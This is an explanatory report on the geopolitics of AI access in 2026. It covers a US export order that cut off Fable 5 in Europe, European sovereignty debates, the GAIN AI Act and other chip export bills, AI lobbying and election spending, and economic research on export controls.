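European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about how Europe should respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint investment in models, chips and efficient computing like the one that created Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not develop models to rival Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to data-centre investments, backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute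 Tübingen said Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked the data centres and electricity to support new competitors.

Röttger's proposal is cheaper and could work sooner, but it depends on European governments being willing to carry out threats. Kutyniok's would take years and might still produce a weaker model. But a weaker model that stays available can be the better choice for a hospital or a tax office, and it would give governments an alternative while they bargain.

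Most European businesses still put adoption and productivity ahead of full sovereignty, though their concern is growing, according to Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research. Her findings are cited in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

According to an article on Mondaq, Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. This could leave Europeans more exposed. If Anthropic can tell Americans apart from foreigners, a new order would cause less disruption in the United States, and officials would face less pressure at home to withdraw it.

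### Can American companies promise to keep the service running?

American companies had started to answer these fears in 2025. That April, Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available". It offered to write the commitment into contracts with European governments, and to keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary.

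Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. A separate German company runs it with staff who live in the EU, and Amazon says the cloud could keep operating if it were cut off from the rest of the world. Google works through European partners. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Thales for a "sovereign cloud" in Germany and with Telefónica for one in Spain. OpenAI has offered national partnerships, including a plan with SAP to provide its models to German public agencies.

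These promises cannot override US export law, so if BIS forbids a company to supply a product, the company must comply even if it has a contract with a European ministry. Few executives would break the law for a customer, because a deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

A company can keep a promise to challenge government orders in court, and Microsoft has a record of bringing such challenges. It fought an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland and won on appeal in 2016, but Congress then passed the CLOUD Act, which gave the authorities the power the court had denied them. Export orders are harder to challenge than warrants because the Export Control Reform Act excludes most ordinary court review.

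A lawsuit also doesn't restore the service unless a judge suspends the order. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, Judge Lin did so 17 days after the company sued, which is fast. The June export order lasted 18 days, so an equally quick ruling would have restored Fable 5 to European customers about a day earlier.

| Offer | Likely result of a US export order |
|---|---|
| Promise to sue | Service stops while the case continues, unless a judge intervenes |
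| European subsidiary and staff | The parent still has to obey, and US rules still apply to American software and chips |
| European-owned operator | Installed software may keep running, but the American supplier may have to stop updates |
| Copies of code stored in Europe | Partners can maintain the software for a time, if they have the skills |
| National partnership for AI models | The developer can withdraw the model if it controls the servers or the weights |

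Local copies offer more protection than legal promises because a court order or an export letter does not delete them. But American export rules still apply to American products after they leave the country, so a European operator that ignored an order could lose access to new chips and software. Cloud software also becomes dangerous to use without security updates.

The equivalent for AI models would be to store a closed model's weights with a trusted European host before any dispute. This may now be legally easier than under the Diffusion Rule, because BIS deleted its specific control on weights in November 2026. But developers have a strong commercial reason to refuse, since someone could steal the weights, and BIS could stop a planned transfer with a letter. Open-weight models avoid the problem because users already have the weights, but Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns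 in The Decoder that Europe should not count on companies continuing to publish them.

In June 2025, French senators tested one of Microsoft's assurances by asking Anton Carniaux, the company's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to US authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that this had not happened. An honest answer about a shutdown order would have to be much the same.

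### The EU code of practice and Washington's response

European rules can also lead American companies to withhold products. In a notice on its *macOS 27* page, Apple said in June 2026 that it would not release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU with its next operating system. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to open some functions to competitors. Apple had delayed Apple Intelligence in the EU for similar reasons in 2024 and released it there the following spring. Siri AI is missing in both China and the EU, although the EU does not require Apple to censor it or use a local model.

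The AI Act is the main European law for developers of large models. Since August 2025, it has required them to document their general-purpose models and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to explain how companies can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies. Other companies must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from regulators.

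Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed, although Google warned that parts of the code could slow European AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

At the time, Meta released its most important models as open weights, which are harder to control after release. That can't fully explain its refusal to sign the code, because Mistral signed and also publishes open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic had less to lose by signing, since they had already published safety frameworks that resembled parts of the code.

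Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but it is still subject to the AI Act and can still operate in the European market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or about $4.9 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. Signatories face the same maximum fine but have a clearer idea of what regulators expect.

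Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the draft code. In February, Trump had ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations that burden American companies. The Commission published the code anyway, and most of the American companies that the US government was defending signed it.

In August 2025 Trump broadened the threats, saying that countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory could face higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. In December the US trade representative named Mistral and SAP among European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. Trump meant to protect American companies' access to Europe, but a threat to withhold chips also gives European governments another reason to look for other suppliers.

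## Congress, lobbying and the 2026 elections

Congress can write limits on chip exports into law, and a president could not then lift them by changing licence policy. AI companies lobbied on several such bills in 2025 and 2026, often against one another. Nvidia helped keep the GAIN AI Act, which Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic supported, out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. Senators put three more export measures into their version of a new defence bill, which negotiators were still working on in late November 2026. By then AI election groups had spent at least $79 million on congressional races, mostly in a dispute over state AI laws.

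### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

GAIN stands for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, led the bill, and its sponsors included the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer. Under the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company that wanted a licence to sell advanced data-centre chips to China or another arms-embargoed country would have had to certify four things:

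1. It had publicly offered the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days, and had given preference to any who took real steps to buy them.
2. It had no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that relied on a similar production process or supply.
3. It did not expect the sale to cause such a backlog, or to reduce production capacity for American buyers, within 12 months.
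4. It was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

Without the certificate, BIS would have had to refuse the licence. The bill also covered any chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which included Nvidia's H20 even though it is below the TPP limits on the control list.

The backlog test was harder to pass than the public-offer requirement. Nvidia could have met the offer requirement by advertising its H20s, since few American buyers would want one when they could buy a better chip. It might still have failed the backlog test if American orders for its better chips were late. But an order counted as backlog only if the seller could not fill it within normal delivery times, so a long queue alone would not have blocked exports.

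The bill would also have relaxed some controls. An American company that BIS designated as "trusted" could have shipped chips without a licence to its own data centres in countries that were not on the restricted list. The company would have had to keep most of its computing power in the United States, pass annual checks and limit ownership by investors from restricted countries to 10 per cent. If designated, Microsoft could have equipped a data centre in Saudi Arabia without waiting for a BIS licence.

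### Supporters and opponents

According to BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports*, Microsoft publicly endorsed the bill, while officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it. Anthropic also supported the bill, and Meta and Google took no position.

Microsoft's support for GAIN was consistent with its opposition to the Diffusion Rule earlier in 2025. The rule limited where Microsoft could build, and GAIN would have made building abroad easier. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports that the bill's corporate backers favoured the exemption for trusted companies.

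Other AI developers may have kept quiet because they needed Nvidia's chips. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supported the bill, as saying that Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line". He was describing a fear rather than a documented case. Some observers suspected that Anthropic could risk annoying Nvidia because it also uses chips from Amazon and Google.

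The main factual dispute was whether American buyers faced a shortage. Supporters argued in ARI's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) that chips for China compete with American orders for the same production lines, packaging capacity and memory. Huang seemed to confirm the shortage when he told investors that "everything is sold out". Nvidia later said that this referred to cloud rentals, not chip sales, and that selling the H20 had no effect on its supply of other products.

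Nvidia was right about the H20s it had already built, since American customers could buy better chips. Its claim was weaker for new production, because the H20 uses a cut-down version of the H100's silicon. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argued that TSMC had not made enough Nvidia chips to meet demand since 2022, so each chip made for China left fewer for customers elsewhere.

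Nvidia warned that the GAIN AI Act would restrict competition worldwide, and the Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied against it. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that the bill would have revived key features of the Diffusion Rule. Both measures gave Americans priority, but the Diffusion Rule capped sales to most of the world. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, which also opposed the bill, says that GAIN's certificate applied to only about two dozen countries.

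### How Nvidia won

The Senate passed its defence bill, which included GAIN, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025, MeriTalk reports. GAIN was in a package of amendments that Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) calls noncontroversial. The vote was on the whole bill, so a senator who disliked GAIN's provisions on chip exports would have had to reject everything else in it too. The House version did not include GAIN, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it.

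That helped Nvidia, which now had to persuade a few negotiators rather than a majority of either chamber. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had been urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure since September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. He argued that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips and that controls would make American companies lose the market. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reports that other White House officials joined the effort in November.

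Huang met Trump and members of Congress in Washington on 3 December. The same day, Bloomberg reported that negotiators had left GAIN out. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, TTNews' reprint of Bloomberg's coverage, calls the omission a loss for Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

Part of the bill survived in BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200, which requires a similar certificate about American orders. GAIN's supporters got a weaker version of their main condition, but in a rule that allows sales of a much faster chip to China. BIS can also remove the condition without Congress's approval.

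### The export bills of 2026

| Bill | What it would do | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress notice and time to review licences for advanced chips bound for adversaries | In the Senate's defence-bill package |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track their AI chips to expose smuggling | In the Senate's defence-bill package |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | In the Senate's defence-bill package |
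| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control the use of American chips over a network | Passed by the House in January, not yet law |

The AI OVERWATCH Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 despite Sacks's opposition. At that point it included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). In February Dario Amodei met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then Warren, who was preparing a Senate version with Banks. By September senators had shortened a two-year review period in the bill to 18 months, which the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, still called "an eternity". A chip can go from Nvidia's best to its second-best in that time, so a long review would work much like a ban.

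In a letter, ITI asked Congress to remove all three measures from the defence bill. ITI, whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, said its members broadly agreed that the bills would harm American technology companies. Anthropic supports the bills and left the association over the letter, as Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) reports. Nvidia had already opposed compulsory chip tracking. OpenAI's and Google's positions are less certain, because a company can stay in a trade association without agreeing with every letter it sends.

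The White House had lobbied against GAIN but gave senators technical help with the three measures. Agencies often help improve the wording of bills they do not support, so this was not an endorsement. Members of both parties and conservative groups such as Heritage Action backed the measures.

The defence bill's passage was in doubt by November. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), lawmakers disagreed about total military spending and possible new military action against Iran. Negotiators were still working on the bill in late November. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take office in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the measures.

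The Remote Access Security Act would still matter after BIS's November rule on foreign data centres, because it would remove doubts about the rule's legal basis.

### What companies report spending

Companies that employ lobbyists in Washington file quarterly reports on their lobbying spending. The annual totals below come mostly from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), and the quarterly figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

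| Company | 2025 ($ million) | April to June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.36 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.10 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | Nearly 3 | 1.2 |

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

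Published totals for Nvidia's lobbying spending differ. Infobae reports $6 million for 2025, compared with $4.9 million in the table, and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026. The 2026 figure can't come from Nvidia's in-house reports alone. Before the third quarter, the company had never reported more than $2 million in a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), so its own reports for those nine months total at most $5.4 million.

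*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, shows a similar gap. It gives a combined third-quarter total of about $7.5 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. These different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they do not explain a total larger than the sum of the reports. The larger figures probably add the separate reports of outside lobbying firms, which counts those firms' fees twice if the companies have already included them in their own reports.

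Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists focused on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. It also reported lobbying on Pentagon procurement while it was suing the department. The June export order can explain only part of the increase, because the Commerce Department issued it less than three weeks before the end of June. OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, and later on antitrust protection for companies that share safety information.

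Lobbying spending is a poor guide to which firms get the policies they want. Nvidia defeated the GAIN AI Act and regained access to China in a year when it reported spending less than a fifth as much on lobbying as Meta. Huang's meetings with Trump probably mattered more than Nvidia's spending on lobbyists.

### The election groups

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It supports a single national framework for AI that would override many state laws.

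Public First Action, a nonprofit with several super PACs, was formed later as a counterweight to Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws, though its head, Brad Carson, would accept a comprehensive federal law in their place. The two groups' positions are closer than their advertising suggests. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after the governor had weakened it. It still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had pushed for a stricter version.

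Anthropic appears to have given Public First Action $40 million. CNBC reported a $20 million gift on 9 July 2026, and Reuters reported what seems to be a second $20 million gift on 22 July. Anthropic does not allow its money to be used on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), and the first gift was for educating the public about AI policy. The restriction keeps Anthropic's corporate money out of campaign advertisements, but if the group uses that money for its educational work, it can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Amodei also gave Public First $1 million himself.

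Meta has set aside $65 million to elect state officials who favour AI. State officials do not license chip exports, so this money could affect state AI rules but not Nvidia's sales to China.

Chip exports were not the main issue for Leading the Future or Public First either. The clearest connection to the issue is Carson, who also heads ARI and, according to MacKenzie's *Senate passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, welcomed the Senate's approval of GAIN. Voters who rejected a candidate backed by one of these groups were therefore not judging export controls.

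### How the candidates fared

*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, compares the two networks. When it was published, two races in which Leading the Future had backed a candidate were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
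| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate shows mainly that it chose safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. (A separate tracker cited by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, counts $79 million in AI spending on congressional races, less than the sum of Bloomberg's figures.)

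The largest contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June. Public First spent about $15 million to support Bores, almost twice what Leading the Future spent against him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores but did not gain an ally. It also lost a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman cancelled after protests from OpenAI's employees.

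Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent more backing the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race than they spent on any other general-election contest, but Graham lost in November. Stan puts that spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million. Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written major state AI laws.

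Candidates did not always agree with the groups that supported them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes these victories partly to anger about data centres. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The new majority will probably be less willing to override state AI laws. Chip export policy may change less, since both parties already supported tighter controls and the White House was the main obstacle to GAIN.

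### Chip sellers and model developers

Nvidia earns money from each chip it sells, whether the buyer is in California or Shenzhen. Model developers buy chips and compete with other companies that use them, so if China gets fewer chips, American developers face weaker rivals and may also find more chips available at home. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon share the developers' interest in a secure supply.

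OpenAI and Google both have mixed interests in export controls. OpenAI competes with Chinese developers, but it also depends on Nvidia and needs export permission for its data-centre project in the UAE. Google develops models and designs its own chips, so it could gain from weaker Chinese rivals but lose from stricter limits on chip sales.

Anthropic argues for export controls on security grounds. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* bases the company's objection to H20 sales on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers use more computing power. If that holds, extra chips would make Chinese systems more capable. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) calls the American lead in computing power essential for national security and prosperity.

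In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Regulatory capture means a company shapes rules to suit itself. Sacks was talking about AI regulation in general, but the same suspicion applies to chip export controls, since Anthropic would profit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

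Anthropic has also taken positions that could cost it money, such as turning away Chinese-owned customers and supporting government authority to block dangerous models. These choices make it less likely that the company is acting purely out of self-interest, though turning away those customers also makes Claude harder to copy. Whether the security argument is right depends less on Anthropic's motives than on how many chips China can make for itself.

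The charge of self-interest fits GAIN better than it fits the 2026 bills. GAIN would have allowed a chip to go to China once American customers had declined it, however useful it was to the Chinese military. It would have slowed exports only while chips were scarce. Its most certain benefits, priority in buying chips and fewer licence requirements abroad, would have gone to large American buyers.

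## What research has found about export controls, firms and lobbying

American suppliers rarely replace the customers they lose to export controls. Chinese companies under the controls shrink, yet they spend more on research and file more patents. Economists have measured these effects mostly for physical goods and know much less about whether lobbying changes the rules. Three theories of how states and firms bargain lead to different predictions for an AI company.

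### Three theories of a firm's position

As global networks grow, most of their traffic tends to pass through a few hubs. In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a state with authority over a hub can collect information there (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). They argue that the state needs both legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. They tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

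The theory predicts that when an AI firm succeeds abroad, its own government will start giving it orders, because the government can use foreigners' dependence on the firm to put pressure on them. Nvidia and Anthropic both fit this prediction. The customer checks that BIS now requires of chip exporters are closer to the panopticon effect. The theory fits open-weight models badly, since there is no hub once thousands of people have copies.

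Raymond Vernon's "obsolescing bargain", from his book *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), concerns a company that invests in a foreign country. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain the steps:

1. Before it invests, the company can choose among several countries, so the government offers good terms.
2. Once the company has built a mine or a factory, it cannot take it away, and the government can hold the investment hostage.
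3. Local competitors learn the business, and the government needs the company less.
4. The government raises taxes or adds conditions, and may eventually seize the assets.

Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got none. The contrast suggests that alliances help, though two companies are too few to prove it. Later tests found much weaker support for Vernon's theory among manufacturers, especially in high technology, because a government that wants a company's next product has reason to treat it well. Eden and colleagues therefore propose a model of repeated bargaining over many policies, in which terms can improve as well as worsen.

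Whether the prediction applies to an AI firm depends on what the firm has built abroad. A data centre in Abu Dhabi is as immobile as a copper mine, but its chips age quickly, and the host needs American approval for new ones. A developer that serves foreign customers from servers at home has almost nothing for a host government to seize, but it can still suffer from the third step, when local substitutes appear. Anthropic's position with the Pentagon weakened in a similar way once the department had other suppliers, although Vernon was not writing about home governments.

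### Why coercion drives customers away

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, the hegemon, that threatens to withhold an input unless foreign firms do as it asks. A firm complies only if complying costs less than losing the input. The hegemon's power is therefore the difference between what the firm can earn with the input and without it.

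Foreign governments can narrow that gap in advance by subsidising a domestic alternative or restricting use of the hegemon's product. In the simplest version of the model, which concerns financial services, every country cuts itself off completely. All of them end up worse off than they would be with neither coercion nor defences against it, because a shared system works better the more people use it. The hegemon can do better by committing to limit its coercion, which gives customers less reason to leave.

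Power also rises steeply as a supplier approaches complete control of a market. The economists' measure uses a standard type of formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. In its simplest form, losing a supplier multiplies a customer's unit cost by

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(ε − 1))

Here *s* is the supplier's share of the customer's spending on the input, and ε (which must be above 1) measures how easily the customer can substitute other suppliers. With ε set at 3 for illustration, the results are:

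| Supplier's share | Unit cost after losing the supplier |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 times as high |
| 50% | 1.4 times as high |
| 85% | 2.6 times as high |
| 95% | 4.5 times as high |

A customer that moves a tenth of its spending to other suppliers gains little protection if its main supplier had 50 per cent of that spending, but a great deal if it had 95 per cent. By this reasoning, Europe could gain some protection from a fairly small domestic AI industry. But the formula assumes that the other suppliers can meet the extra demand without raising prices. Huawei could not, so Nvidia's falling share in China overstates how much leverage the United States lost there.

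Customers can replace an AI model more easily than a chip, since a business that uses a model over a network can often switch to a rival's in days. An order against one developer therefore gives Washington little power over foreign users. Orders against every American developer would give it more, until Chinese open-weight models are good enough to replace American ones.

*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines whether a hegemon should press foreign firms or their governments. Suppose it wants a country to give up a rival's technology. Each firm that does so makes the technology a little less useful to the others. Firms ignore this effect, so it takes less pressure to persuade them than to persuade their government. But a government can make one industry change its behaviour to protect another that the hegemon has threatened. The United States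 has tried both approaches. It required G42 to remove Huawei's equipment as a condition of getting chips, and in November 2026 it threatened South-East Asian governments with import restrictions if they tolerated evasion.

### What controls cost American suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed measurements in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper revised in 2025. They identified American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. Their stock-market sample covers 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. They also compared the accounts of affected suppliers with those of American firms of similar size in the same industry that exported to China, but not to listed customers. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after.

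| Outcome for the supplier | Change after its customer was listed |
|---|---|
| Share price, adjusted for market movements | Down 2.5% within 20 days |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital investment | No significant change |
| Bank lending | Smaller term loans, higher interest margins and shorter maturities |

The average supplier lost $857 million in market value. Crosignani and colleagues multiply this by 156 to get a total of about $130 billion. That total reflects what investors expected in the weeks after each announcement, and a few very large companies probably account for much of it. The figures for revenue and jobs may also be slightly too high, because they left out 17 suppliers for which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the share price most, so the sample overrepresents harmful cases.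 They report similar but less precise results with those suppliers included.

Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. They also pulled back further than the law required, ending 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and starting 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that those customers would be listed next or would resell the goods to listed companies.

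Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau paper, found a similar spillover from the American controls on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected firms also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. In *Food Fight*, Basker and Kamal (2025) studied the opposite case, Russia's 2014 ban on many American foods. Firms that relied heavily on Russian buyers were more likely to go out of business. Survivors sold more to neighbouring countries, but not enough to cover their losses, and took up to five years to recover. Crosignani and colleagues' three-year window may therefore be too short to capture a recovery.

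Defenders of export controls accept that the controls have costs. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* argues that what matters is American firms' position relative to foreign competitors, and that controls must also stop foreign suppliers. The first point is a fair criticism of any study that counts only lost sales, but the evidence suggests that foreign suppliers often replace American ones. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found that US measures reduced American chip exports, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies added new domestic suppliers and that their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more.

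These results apply quite well to chip designers, which can be left with stock made for one market, but less well to model developers. If OpenAI loses a customer in Germany, it can use the same computing power for a customer in Texas the same day, and it will probably find one as long as computing power is scarce. The tendency to withdraw further than the law requires applies better to model developers. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners because it could not tell them apart.

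Researchers can't repeat the New York Fed study for AI models because there are too few developers to form a comparison group. They also can't estimate the cost of the June order from Anthropic's share price, because the company had no publicly traded shares until November 2026.

### How restricted Chinese firms respond

In 2007 BIS began requiring licences for certain goods with both military and civilian uses if the exporter knew they were going to the Chinese military. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, and the final rule covered 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories.

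Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to their earlier average, and imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so foreign substitutes did not fill the gap. Compared with the other group, the affected firms:

- spent 49.1 per cent more on research and development
- filed 41.3 per cent more patent applications, including some in fields unrelated to the controlled goods
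- employed 30.4 per cent more active inventors

Patent applications in the restricted technologies rose most among Chinese companies that already made the controlled goods and supplied the affected firms. These companies' applications in those technologies rose by 361 per cent, while their other applications did not increase significantly.

The comparison is good but not perfect. BIS had dropped the 18 categories partly because they mattered less to the military, and China was expanding its military at the time, so some of the extra research on controlled goods might have happened without the American rule. A patent application also doesn't prove that anyone has made a product as good as the American one.

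*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies that were not on it, using financial accounts from 2012 to 2024. The researchers work at MITRE, a research organisation that advises the US government. Being put on the list reduced revenue by 58 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent, but had no significant effect on solvency.

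The sample covers about an eighth of the 1,227 Chinese entities that BIS had listed. It includes only companies that kept publishing accounts for at least three years after listing, so it leaves out any that failed quickly. The economists also could not see whether listed companies had moved their business to new, unlisted ones. If many did, the true loss of revenue is smaller than 58 per cent.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because a company can shrink and still invent more. Albertson and colleagues cite several papers that found more patents or higher research intensity after a listing. If the papers on intensity measure research as a share of sales, an increase may not mean that companies spent more on research, because the share also rises when sales fall and research spending stays the same.

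Restrictions can also reduce the exchange of knowledge. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields compared with other fields. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because the American market had become less attractive.

The 2007 rule is a useful precedent for controls on AI chips, and the way China's domestic suppliers responded to it is most relevant to Huawei. But a firm can file a patent within a year or two of losing an input, while to make a competitive chip it also needs factories and equipment that the United States restricts separately.

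Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted "forks" on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are copies of a project that developers make in order to change it. Around major American policy events, Chinese projects related to language models gained an average of 0.143 forks a week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

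An extra 0.143 forks a week is a modest change, about one more copy of each project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues describe it as an association. Beijing had been promoting open-source software before the October 2022 controls, and ChatGPT appeared less than two months after them, so Chinese developers had other reasons to take up open models. The study still supports Clayton and colleagues' prediction that customers who fear losing access will invest in alternatives.

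### Does lobbying pay?

Estimates of the return on lobbying differ enormously, mainly because researchers measure different things. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared what companies had spent on lobbying for a 2004 tax break with the tax they saved, and calculated a return of more than $220 for each dollar. That method attributes the entire saving to lobbying, although Congress might have passed the tax break anyway. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) estimated the effect of lobbying spending on each proposal's chance of becoming law. The effect was very small, but so much money was at stake that the average return still exceeded 130 per cent.

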